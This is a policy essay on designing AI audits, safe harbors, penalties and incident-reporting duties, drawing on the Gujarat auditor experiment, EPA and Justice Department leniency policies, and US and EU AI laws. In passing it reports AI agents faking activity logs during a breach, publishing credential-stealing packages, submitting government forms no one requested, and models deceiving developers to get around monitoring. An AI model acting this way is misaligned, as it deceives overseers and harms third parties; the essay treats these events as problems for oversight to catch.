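The best evidence on how to make auditors more truthful comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

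They left half the plants under the old system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor. For the other half, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of taking measurements.
- They sent an independent team, unannounced, to repeat a randomly chosen 20 percent of the measurements.
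- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how well their figures matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, many auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Repeat measurements showed that 29 percent of readings falsely indicated compliance. Some auditors charged less than it would have cost to take the measurements, so they probably made up some of the numbers.

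With the changes, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Duflo and colleagues also found the improvement when they compared the same auditors' work at both groups of plants, so it did not come from using more honest auditors. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants cut the most.

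Gujarat's old audit system had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify them for inaccurate reports. Desai's proposals for AI include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews. Qualifications and rotation did not prevent widespread false reporting in Gujarat while the plants chose and paid their auditors.

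An AI agency could copy the experiment by assigning auditors itself, paying them from a levy on developers and having a second team rerun a fifth of their tests. It could not safely copy only the cheapest part, because Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together and can't say how much each one contributed. They do have some non-experimental evidence that tying pay to accuracy helped. Two teams testing the same AI model are also more likely to disagree than two teams measuring the same chimney, because one may be better at drawing out the model's abilities. An agency that paid auditors for agreeing with the second team might therefore teach them to run only simple tests.

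A theory by the economist Rahman, which Duflo and colleagues mention, suggests a way to measure effort. An employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the person monitoring it reports the change. Similarly, an AI auditor could plant forty realistic records of dangerous behavior in a developer's logs. If the developer's own search turned up thirty of them, it would probably find about three-quarters of similar real incidents. Larkfield should do much better on this test than Oakmere, and neither could prepare for it by writing a better document. The test would reveal less about dangers unlike the planted ones.

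### Employees and government testers

Staff often know about an omission that an auditor would need months to find. OpenAI employees reportedly raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach. Brundage and colleagues want protected channels for employees to report what their company has withheld from auditors. They also suggest rewards, including payments, at the highest level of assurance, to employees who reveal computing power the company has not accounted for.

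Employees can add a lot to the detection rate even if each one is unlikely to report. Suppose twenty Oakmere employees know that the company hid a hazard, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 33 percent. If only three people know, it falls to about 6 percent, so Oakmere could protect itself by telling fewer people. Employees who own shares would also lose money if a report damaged the company, which is one reason to offer a reward. Rewards could also bring in false or trivial accusations, so someone would still have to check each report.

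Employees can't report a hazard that nobody at the company has found, but they can report that the tests described in the company's safety document never took place. Government testers can look for the hazard themselves. If they find that Oakmere's model can attack water pumps and Oakmere's report omits this, the company either missed the danger or hid it. In the earlier example of 200 developers, most of the missed hazards were at careless firms, so a miss is a good reason to look more closely at a company.

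Governments differ widely in how much testing they can do. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that its American counterpart has far fewer resources. Government testers don't need fees from developers, but where testing is voluntary they need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. They also answer to politicians, who may want a favored company to pass. An agency could reduce that risk by having government testers and private auditors examine the same model and comparing their findings.

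### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers object that auditors would learn trade secrets. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that some of its safety information is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious people. It presented deep access for evaluators as the alternative to publishing that information. Other industries already share secrets with outsiders under strict terms. For example, a company considering buying a competitor can have a separate team examine the competitor's confidential files without passing them to its managers. AI auditors may work for several competing developers, so an agency would also need to keep what they learn about one company from reaching another.

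Some evidence supports the security objection, because attackers have targeted METR itself. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at its expense. In May it saw attackers probing its systems, and they tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

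Auditors can reduce the risk of leaks by working on the developer's premises, so that sensitive files need not leave the building. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given the METR team company equipment and workspace. But a developer might be able to watch what auditors do on its computers and learn what they are about to test. Brundage and colleagues want secure testing environments that prevent both leaks and spying on auditors. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried one version, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

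Cost is a weaker objection for large developers than for small ones. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a moderate one $1 million or more. High or very high assurance could cost several million dollars a year. A company that spends billions on computing could easily afford any of these, but the same expense might keep a careful start-up out of the safe harbor. A levy that rose with revenue would shift more of the cost to the largest firms.

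An audit can also wrongly fault a careful company. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR sent participants a draft a week before publication and made minor corrections in response to their comments, but it did not ask for their approval. A safe harbor could use the same procedure to reduce such errors without letting members veto unwelcome findings.

Qualified people may be harder to find than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialized nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. They think wider recruiting could probably provide limited audits for most developers, but not the highest levels of assurance for all of them. An agency would therefore have to decide which developers to examine closely before it knew which ones were careless.

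## What should a developer lose, and on what grounds?

Suppose an auditor finds that Oakmere has faked its tests for two years. The mildest penalty would end its protection from that day and leave its earlier reports protected. In the worked example, three years of protection were worth 100 to Oakmere and the paperwork cost 5. If it loses only the third year, it keeps protection worth about 67 and is still 62 ahead, so this penalty wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain.

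Losing future protection could also hurt Larkfield more than Oakmere. If the safe harbor covers only the disclosure penalty, it is worth most to a firm that expects to file many reports. Larkfield might file a dozen next year and Oakmere two. Oakmere may have no use for the program once its most dangerous model is on the market.

### What stronger penalties would cost each firm

A harsher rule would also remove protection from past reports. Suppose each unprotected report exposes a firm to $10 million in fines and legal costs. Losing protection would then cost Larkfield $120 million for its twelve reports and Oakmere $20 million for its two. If Oakmere has a 30 percent chance of being caught for misconduct, and Larkfield, which did nothing wrong, has a 5 percent chance of being falsely flagged, each would lose the same $6 million on average. It would be safer to remove protection only from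 reports that were false or that helped to hide another hazard. Larkfield could then lose protection for one report and keep it for the other eleven.

Fines for false statements are better targeted, because the amount doesn't depend on how much a firm has reported. Oakmere could avoid them by saying very little, so the program should require specific statements. Before each release, a senior manager could certify how many times testers had tried to get past each safety filter, and that the company had reported every serious hazard it knew of. A manager who signed this while holding twenty unreported logs of attacks on water pumps would be lying. The fines could also cover negligent misreporting, as Kolt and colleagues suggested. Negligence is easier to prove than lying, but a firm that files twelve detailed reports has more chances to make a mistake than one that files two vague ones.

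The government already holds the refundable deposit that Kolt and colleagues proposed, so it doesn't have to sue for the money. But returning the deposit in stages weakens the deterrent. Suppose faking the tests for one profitable release is worth 60 to Oakmere. With a deposit of 300 at stake, a detection rate just over 20 percent would deter it. If the government has already returned 200, the rate has to exceed 60 percent. The agency should therefore hold the full deposit until some time after the firm leaves. Both firms lose the same interest while their money is tied up, so the deposit distinguishes between them only through forfeiture. A careful start-up may not have the cash, so the deposit should rise with revenue.

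The penalty that best distinguishes between the two firms is taking back what a firm gained by skipping the work. The EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), the revised text of its Audit Policy, allows this even for firms that meet every other condition. The agency compares them to late taxpayers, who expect to pay interest. If Oakmere skipped tests to release a model two months early and earned $80 million in that time, it would owe the $80 million. Larkfield ran the tests, so it would have no such gain to repay even if inspectors wrongly faulted it. The gain is hard to estimate, since nobody knows exactly when Oakmere would otherwise have released the model.

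Public removal from the program is riskier. Larkfield's customers may have chosen it because it seemed careful, so a wrongful removal could hurt Larkfield more than a deserved one would hurt Oakmere. An announcement should at least give the reason, because hiding a hazard is much worse than finishing a repair a week late.

Exclusion for a set time stops a firm from rejoining the next day. But while excluded, Oakmere would have less reason to report its hazards. Kolt and colleagues also proposed that only developers that contribute safety information should receive it from others. Under that rule, an excluded Oakmere would miss warnings about dangers its rivals had found, which could make its models more dangerous. Withholding the legal protection but still sending the warnings would be better. The exclusion could last until at least a year had passed and auditors had checked one full release,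 since a developer may replace its models several times in three years.

### Four grounds for revocation

The grounds for these penalties largely determine how often a careful firm suffers them. An agency could revoke protection if it proved any of the following:

- A manager responsible for safety or reporting knew of a serious hazard, or deliberately avoided following up a specific warning of one, and the developer did not report it within 21 days.
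- The developer told the agency something it knew to be false, or left out a fact that it knew would make its report misleading.
- The developer neither fixed a reported hazard nor contained it within 60 days, or by a later date that the agency had approved in writing.
- The same hazard returned from the same cause within three years, because the developer had not taken the preventive steps it promised.

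The words about avoiding a warning are meant to stop Oakmere from telling its testers to keep bad news from managers. Similarly, a company that learns of a possible violation and doesn't investigate is ineligible for the US Justice Department's antitrust leniency program, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Division Announces Update to Its Leniency Program*. A firm that runs no tests has no results to conceal, but it would have to lie about the tests in its certificate.

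A developer can contain a hazard by withholding the model, even if researchers don't yet know how to fix the hazard. Under the rule on repetition, a second failure counts only if it has the same cause as the first, because people keep finding new ways past safety filters. If any second filter failure counted, Larkfield would probably be the first repeat offender, since it tests its filters most.

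On broader grounds, developers would lose protection for honest errors. Anthropic's first scan of its cybersecurity tests missed a break-in that the company found later. If a firm could lose its protection for any incomplete report, Anthropic would have risked its own by reporting that break-in.

A missed hazard should lead to an inspection, which might uncover one of the four grounds for revoking protection, but it should not be a ground itself. Revoking protection for every missed hazard would mostly penalize careless firms, which missed far more hazards in the example of 200 developers. But it would also give a firm that later found a hazard it had missed a strong reason not to report it.

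### An immunity that prosecutors could not take back

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division gives immunity to the first company that reports a cartel and meets its conditions. In January 2003, it granted conditional immunity to Stolt-Nielsen, a shipping company that had divided up customers with two rivals. Stolt-Nielsen stated that it had taken "prompt and effective action" to end its part in the scheme when it discovered it. Its top lawyer had warned about the scheme in early 2002. The division came to believe that the company had continued to take part until November 2002, and it revoked the immunity in March 2004.

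The trial judge's ruling, *United States of America v. Stolt-Nielsen S.A., et al* (Kauffman, 2007), dismissed the charges. The agreement gave no date for the discovery, and in it the government promised not to prosecute anything the company had done in connection with the scheme before January 15, 2003. The judge held that the government had to prove a serious breach, and that any ambiguity counted against the government because it had written the agreement. The government had also given the company no opportunity to respond before revoking the agreement. By then, prosecutors had used the company's evidence to convict both rivals, which paid a total of $62 million in fines.

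The division thought it had a strong case. In *Scott Hammond on Stolt-Nielsen*, a senior official there told Vascott that six participants in the cartel had described the company's continued involvement. The official also said the division would tighten the wording of its standard letter. A model letter from the Department of Justice promises companies written notice and a meeting before any final decision to revoke leniency.

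An AI agency should offer the same notice. It should also define when a developer has discovered a hazard, and limit protection to the hazards that the developer has described. A promise covering everything a developer did before a certain date would also cover any hazards the developer had left out.

### What the EPA and the Justice Department require

Outside antitrust, the Justice Department has a separate policy for companies that report their own crimes. The department's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies* summarizes the current version, which took effect department-wide in March 2026. Many of that version's definitions come from the department's 2025 *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*. The table compares these terms with the EPA's.

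| | EPA Audit Policy | Justice Department policy |
|---|---|---|
| How the firm finds the problem | Voluntarily; it earns more if it used an audit or a compliance system | No set method |
| Deadline for reporting | 21 days after any employee has good reason to suspect a violation | Reasonably promptly |
| If someone else finds it first | Generally no leniency | Generally no full leniency, with an exception for some whistleblower cases |
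| Correction | Within 60 days, or longer with written notice; the firm must also repair any harm and prevent a recurrence | Analyze the causes, discipline staff and run an effective compliance program |
| What can rule out leniency | Serious harm or imminent danger, repeated violations, or breach of an earlier order | Serious, widespread or very harmful misconduct, or earlier offenses, though prosecutors can still be lenient |
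| Full reward | No punitive fine, and generally no recommendation to prosecute | No prosecution |
| What the firm may still owe | Its gains from the violation | Its gains and compensation for victims |

The EPA's extra reward for systematic discovery is an asymmetric cost in practice. A firm that finds a violation through a proper audit pays none of the punitive fine, while a firm that finds one by chance gets 75 percent off. On a punitive fine of $4 million, the second firm would still owe $1 million. Oakmere might set up an audit system that exists only on paper, but the EPA requires the firm to document how the system found the violation and can make it publish a description of the system.

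The 21-day deadline runs from discovery, so it doesn't penalize firms for searching old records. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications within about two weeks of finding them, so it would have met the deadline unless an employee had good reason to suspect the problem much earlier. OpenAI's case would have been weaker. It announced its role in the Hugging Face breach 24 days after the June alarm, which was three days late if the alarm gave staff good reason to suspect a violation, and the victim had already announced the breach.

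An AI agency should not copy the EPA's exclusion for dangerous violations. The Audit Policy denies leniency for a violation that "may have presented an imminent and substantial endangerment", and EPA (2021) restated that rule two decades later. Applied to AI, the rule could deny leniency to a developer that reports a model capable of attacking water plants, which is the kind of danger the government wants to hear about. A better rule would deny leniency to a developer that knew of a danger and released the model without containing it, and protect a developer that reported the danger first.

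The two policies also treat compulsory reports differently. The EPA requires only that the firm found the violation voluntarily, and it can be lenient even if the law required the firm to report it. The Justice Department's definition, which the National Law Review quotes, excludes misconduct that a company already had a duty to disclose to the department. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a report made only to regulators or state officials generally doesn't qualify, though it may earn the company some credit. Larkfield could tell an AI agency everything and still not qualify for full leniency from federal prosecutors, so an AI statute would have to make one report count for both.

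### Giving firms less to advertise

Oakmere might join mainly for the good press, so the program should offer little of it. The simplest way is to protect individual reports and give the firm no special status. Oakmere could then say it had reported a hazard, but it could not call itself a government-approved safe developer.

The agency could also keep the membership list private and forbid members to advertise that they belong. Customers then couldn't hold it against Oakmere for staying out, so Oakmere would be under less pressure to join and fake the work. But Larkfield would also have less reason to join, because it couldn't use membership to show customers that it is careful. American courts might also treat a ban on truthful advertising as a restriction on free speech. Protecting only reports avoids most of that problem, because it leaves little to advertise.

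If the agency publishes anything about members' performance, it should report their fixes rather than their filings. The EPA already publishes the terms of its agreements with firms, including the violation, the remedy and the schedule for returning to compliance. After outside testers had confirmed a fix, an AI agency could similarly report that attacks that used to get past a developer's filter one time in forty now succeed one time in four thousand. If Oakmere made fifty trivial filings, the public record would show fifty trivial repairs. The agency should not combine fixes into a score, because a developer could raise its score by leaving easy flaws in place to fix later.

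Victims should keep their right to compensation, as they do under the Justice Department's policy. The antitrust program goes further and requires a restitution plan for the specific misconduct. Keeping this right also makes the safe harbor less attractive to Oakmere.

Whether victims should be able to use the report itself is harder to decide. The EPA opposes laws that keep audits out of evidence because, it argues, they hide facts from investigators and from the people harmed. As a compromise, it does not use audit reports to start investigations, but it does seek any information it needs if it has independent reason to suspect a violation. In favor of such laws, pollution tended to fall in states that barred audits as evidence. An AI law could bar only the report and still let the water plant's operator demand Larkfield's test logs and question its staff.

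### One company, two flaws

Suppose Oakmere joins a safe harbor in January. In February its testers discover that its model can attack water pumps. Fixing this would delay the release and cost $30 million, so a vice president decides not to report it. In March Oakmere finds a minor flaw that lets users see the titles of other people's conversations, and promptly reports and fixes it. In September criminals use the model to damage a water plant, and an employee tells the agency about the February tests.

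Without a safe harbor, Oakmere would owe fines of $2 million for the minor flaw and $40 million for the serious one, plus $50 million in compensation to the plant. The last column of the table uses an assumed 25 percent chance, as of February, that the attack would happen and the truth would come out.

| Rule | Fine for the minor flaw | Fine for the serious flaw | Compensation | Total | Average cost of hiding it |
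|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket immunity for members | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Protection limited to the report | $0 | $40 million | $50 million | $90 million | $22.5 million |
| Retroactive revocation | $2 million | $40 million | $50 million | $92 million | $23 million |
| Retroactive revocation and loss of a $60 million deposit | $2 million | $40 million | $50 million | $152 million | $38 million |

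Under blanket immunity, Oakmere pays nothing and the plant bears the whole loss. Limiting protection to the report accounts for most of the increase in what Oakmere pays, because Oakmere never reported the serious flaw and so has no protection for it. Retroactive revocation adds only $2 million, since Oakmere's only report was about something minor. Neither rule would have changed the vice president's decision, because hiding the flaw still cost less on average than the $30 million needed to fix it. With the deposit at stake, reporting and fixing the flaw would have been cheaper than hiding it.

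Antitrust prosecutors have another answer to this problem, called Penalty Plus. When a company pleads guilty to one antitrust offense but fails to report others, the Department of Justice seeks a heavier penalty for the unreported offenses. The size of the increase depends on why the company failed to report them, according to JD Supra. If the fine for Oakmere's hidden flaw rose from $40 million to $100 million, hiding it would cost $37.5 million on average, even with the March report still protected. That would deter Oakmere about as well as the deposit does, and Larkfield would not have to worry about losing protection for its earlier reports.

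The outcome should be different if the February logs existed but nobody had read them or warned the managers. Oakmere would then have concealed nothing. It would keep its deposit and its protection for the March report, although the plant could still sue it for negligence.

### Would harsh penalties frighten careful firms away?

Larkfield might stay out if one mistaken finding could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. This risk depends on the grounds for the penalty as well as its size. Requiring proof that a manager knew of a hazard would let some guilty firms escape, but it would also protect innocent ones. If it lowered the detection rate from 30 to 20 percent and the false-flag rate from 5 to 1 percent, raising the penalty from 300 to 400 in the worked example would still keep Oakmere out. Larkfield's average gain from joining would rise from 40 to 55 despite the harsher penalty,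 because it would be penalized much less often.

Smaller penalties for smaller failures would help too. Under the Justice Department's 2026 policy, a company that reports in good faith but misses a technical condition can still get 50 to 75 percent off the low end of the usual range of fines if it cooperates fully and corrects the problem. According to Paul, Weiss, prosecutors must tell companies as soon as practicable whether they are eligible. An AI agency could similarly reduce the protection for a late report without reducing it for the developer's other reports.

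Some evidence suggests that firms will accept strict conditions. By October 1999, about 670 organizations had used the Audit Policy to disclose possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and 88 percent of the users who answered an EPA survey said they would use it again. But the survey left out firms that the conditions had deterred. The EPA had also never used the exclusion for serious harm or danger, so the respondents had little experience of the policy at its harshest.

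A company can suffer badly even if it wins. More than four years passed between the suspension of Stolt-Nielsen's agreement and the dismissal of the charges, and police arrested its managing director during that time. A developer's lawyers would remember that case, so a right to reply before revocation would only partly reassure them.

### Would the government ever use them?

Officials may be reluctant to punish a company they need. If government offices relied on Oakmere's models, and only a few other firms could replace them, the agency might overlook a concealed hazard. Agencies have been slow to act even when they had thousands of firms to choose from. OSHA, for example, let sites with poor injury records stay in its program. By early 2008, Stolt-Nielsen was the only company the Antitrust Division had tried to remove from a leniency program that began in 1978. The official Vascott interviewed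 cited this as evidence that the division didn't take revocation lightly. The lack of other attempts could also mean that few companies deserved removal, or that the division missed some that did.

Revocation is easier to use than a ban, because the government could take away Oakmere's legal protection and keep using its models. Protection could also lapse automatically if a developer missed a repair deadline and had not asked for more time. Victims could argue in court that a developer had broken the conditions, even if the agency preferred not to act.

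Finding concealment requires a judgment about what managers knew, so the penalty can't be automatic. Congress could give that judgment to a judge or a panel with no role in buying AI models. It could also require the agency to publish its reasons whenever it found concealment and left the protection in place. The Justice Department's policy has a milder version of this rule, which requires prosecutors to explain in each settlement why the company received the credit it did.

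## Would a duty on every developer work better than sorting?

If a safe harbor sorted developers perfectly, Larkfield would join and Oakmere would stay outside with its hazards unreported. In the earlier example of 200 developers, the models had 90 serious hazards, 60 of them at careless firms. The table shows how many of these hazards the government would hear about under different rules. It assumes that firms outside a safe harbor report nothing and that firms under a duty obey it.

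| Rule | Reports from careful firms | Reports from careless firms | Share of the 90 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor that only careful firms join | 24 | 0 | 27% |
| Duty on every firm to report what it finds | 24 | 12 | 40% |
| The same duty, if careful firms respond by searching as little as careless ones | 6 | 12 | 20% |
| Duty on every firm to search as hard as careful firms do, and report the results | 24 | 48 | 80% |

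A duty to report would by itself add only 12 hazards, because careless firms haven't found the other 48. Making those firms search properly would add 36 more. A duty can also backfire if careful firms search less because they are afraid of what they might find. If their detection rate fell from 80 percent to below 40 percent, the government would receive fewer reports than it would from the selective program.

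### Duty, protection or liability

In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature chose a duty, finding that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent or insufficient and that the government needed mandatory reports. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. OpenAI now holds a similar view. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that the company wanted the state to strengthen the law after the Hugging Face breach. A developer that already reports its incidents has a commercial reason to favor a duty, since its rivals would have to report theirs too.

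Other proposals would protect any developer that reports, careful or not. The safe harbor that Kolt and colleagues proposed works this way. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), suggests a similar rule for Europe, modeled on aviation, where people who report incidents can escape sanctions. In a milder version, European regulators would treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and would monitor them before resorting to fines. Neither version would reveal a hazard that Oakmere never looked for.

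Supporters of full liability would give developers no protection. The closest proposal to this position is the bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy, which would make developers liable for their agents' hacking. A developer that has to pay for all the harm it causes has a strong reason to prevent it. But victims can sue only after the harm, and only if someone traces it to the developer. Until then, the disclosure penalty still discourages reporting.

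California's law combines a duty with existing liability, because it leaves all other legal remedies in place. Its sponsors gave up liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against the bill, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

### What the laws require

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). All three laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place heavier duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The table draws on the text of California's law. For New York and Illinois, it draws on a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI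 Safety Law*, and on Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined in much the same way | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
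| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incidents, defined in much the same way | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

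California recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes that the law lists.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke deception don't count.

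Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. LawAI points out that a developer can limit what officials learn by assessing that risk less thoroughly. Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year, and it sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. If Oakmere ignored its own framework, such an audit could reveal it.

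Congress could displace all three state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post about the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, says the bill would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The post warns that if a court struck down the bill's own transparency duties, the states' rules would stay displaced and nothing would replace them.

### Incidents that the duties miss

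At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The breach killed and injured nobody, so only the fourth category could have applied. OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, but someone would still have had to judge whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. LawAI argues that no developer can make that judgment with confidence.

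Fischer and Presta found that no AI breakout by late November had clearly met the states' definitions. Larkfield's discovery wouldn't meet them either, because nobody has yet used its model to attack a water plant. Even if criminals used it that way and hurt 200 people, the attack might not count, because the law's cyberattack category covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

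The law also has a gap for smaller companies. Every developer of a frontier model must report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalty applies only to those with revenue above $500 million. A capable model may also fall outside the law because it needs less computing power than the law's threshold. LawAI could not establish from public data whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach had exceeded that threshold.

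It is hard to know how well even large companies are complying. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. A month later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish promised risk assessments, including on loss of control, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

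The EU AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, but its definition also fits AI breakouts poorly. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" probably means physical objects, so a hacked server may not count. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts. The Act may also not cover a model that a company uses only internally and never sells in Europe.

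OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office anyway. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and keys. OpenAI did not report that incident, and LawAI thinks uncertainty about the definition may be part of the reason.

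A report also does little good if nobody finds out what went wrong. GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. California's law doesn't authorize the state's emergency office to order a technical investigation either. METR and Redwood Research did investigate the Hugging Face breach, but they needed OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reported that OpenAI limited them to events over 18 days, and that they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

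### Broader definitions

In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published voluntary practices with a definition that would cover many of these cases. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those policies can be implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

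The Hugging Face breach fits this definition easily. Anthropic's visa applications probably fit too, because the model's operator would not have wanted it to submit forms to a real government website, even though nobody had told it not to. But the definition excludes actions that a person instructed, so it would not cover criminals who used Larkfield's model against a water plant. It also leaves developers to set the criteria for severity. "Notify Government" is one of the ten practices, but no company has to follow it.

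GovAI wants the compulsory rules to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Its September brief also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on what data developers must preserve, and better ways of tracing an AI agent to the company responsible. Developers would have to plan repairs, regulators would check that they had made them, and other companies would learn the lessons. GovAI also recommends piloting safe harbors alongside these duties to encourage early and candid reports.

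LawAI's advice to California, which is already considering amendments, focuses on events that a company can recognize without estimating the risk of catastrophe. A developer would have to report a cyberattack that its model carried out on its own, a model's escape from its controls, or the theft of unreleased weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. LawAI would apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the computing threshold. It would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company could not avoid the duty by choosing not to look for them.

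### Why a duty still needs some protection

That last proposal addresses the main limit of any reporting duty, which is that even a fully compliant developer can't report incidents it misses. California's 15 days start when a developer discovers an incident, so they may never start for a firm that doesn't monitor its models. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reported that many researchers at AI companies thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened over the summer.

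A firm that does discover an incident may still prefer to hide it. Suppose that reporting would cost Oakmere $10 million in fines and legal fees, and that the government has a 25 percent chance of finding out if Oakmere says nothing. If the government finds out, Oakmere pays the same $10 million plus California's maximum penalty of $1 million. Hiding the incident therefore costs an average of $2.75 million, which is 25 percent of $11 million, so Oakmere doesn't report it.

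The government could change that result by raising the penalty for silence above $30 million. The EU's maximum fine is already higher than that for a company with revenue of more than about €1 billion. If better tracing of agents raised the chance of discovery to 50 percent, a penalty of just over $10 million would be enough. Alternatively, a safe harbor could reduce the cost of reporting to less than $2.75 million. With a duty in place, the safe harbor has to make obeying the law cheaper than breaking it, but it no longer has to attract the right members.

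California does little to protect firms that report incidents, apart from keeping the reports out of public records. Officials may pass the reports to the federal government, and the law does not stop regulators or plaintiffs from using their contents. European rules are slightly more reassuring, because under the EU's code of practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

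### A compulsory minimum

The government could require some reports and protect firms that volunteer more. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed combining mandatory and voluntary reporting after studying systems in other sectors. For AI, the mandatory part could cover events that outsiders might later prove had happened, such as the cyberattacks and thefts LawAI discusses, and the results of a few named tests that every developer must run. The voluntary part would cover near misses and discoveries like Larkfield's, which depend on the developer's curiosity.

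LawAI and GovAI would also both require developers to report near misses. But LawAI's version depends partly on whether the developer thinks an event matters to public safety. Oakmere could say that it saw the event and did not think it mattered, and officials would struggle to prove otherwise. Protection seems more likely than the threat of a penalty to get developers to share this kind of evidence.

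This combination could restore some of the sorting that a universal duty gives up. In the example of 200 developers, suppose a compulsory test finds half of all hazards, whichever firm runs it. Careful firms then have to report 15 hazards and careless firms 30. Careful firms keep searching until they have found 80 percent of their hazards, which adds 9 voluntary reports, while careless firms find and report 3 more by chance. The government learns of 57 of the 90 hazards, or 63 percent. Careless firms file two-thirds of the compulsory reports, but careful firms file three-quarters of the voluntary ones, so officials could learn something about a developer from what it reports beyond the minimum, as long as they ignored trivial filings.

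If only voluntary reports had protection, a developer whose agents had hacked another company would face the full disclosure penalty for the report the government most needs, and would be tempted to describe the attack as a near miss to gain protection. It would be better to bar the use of both mandatory and voluntary reports as evidence, without excusing the conduct they describe.

Some developers will honestly misjudge which kind of incident they have. If they lost their protection for a mistake, their lawyers could spend most of the 72 hours allowed for reporting arguing about how to classify the incident. A single form for both kinds of report would let a developer describe what happened and leave the agency to classify it.
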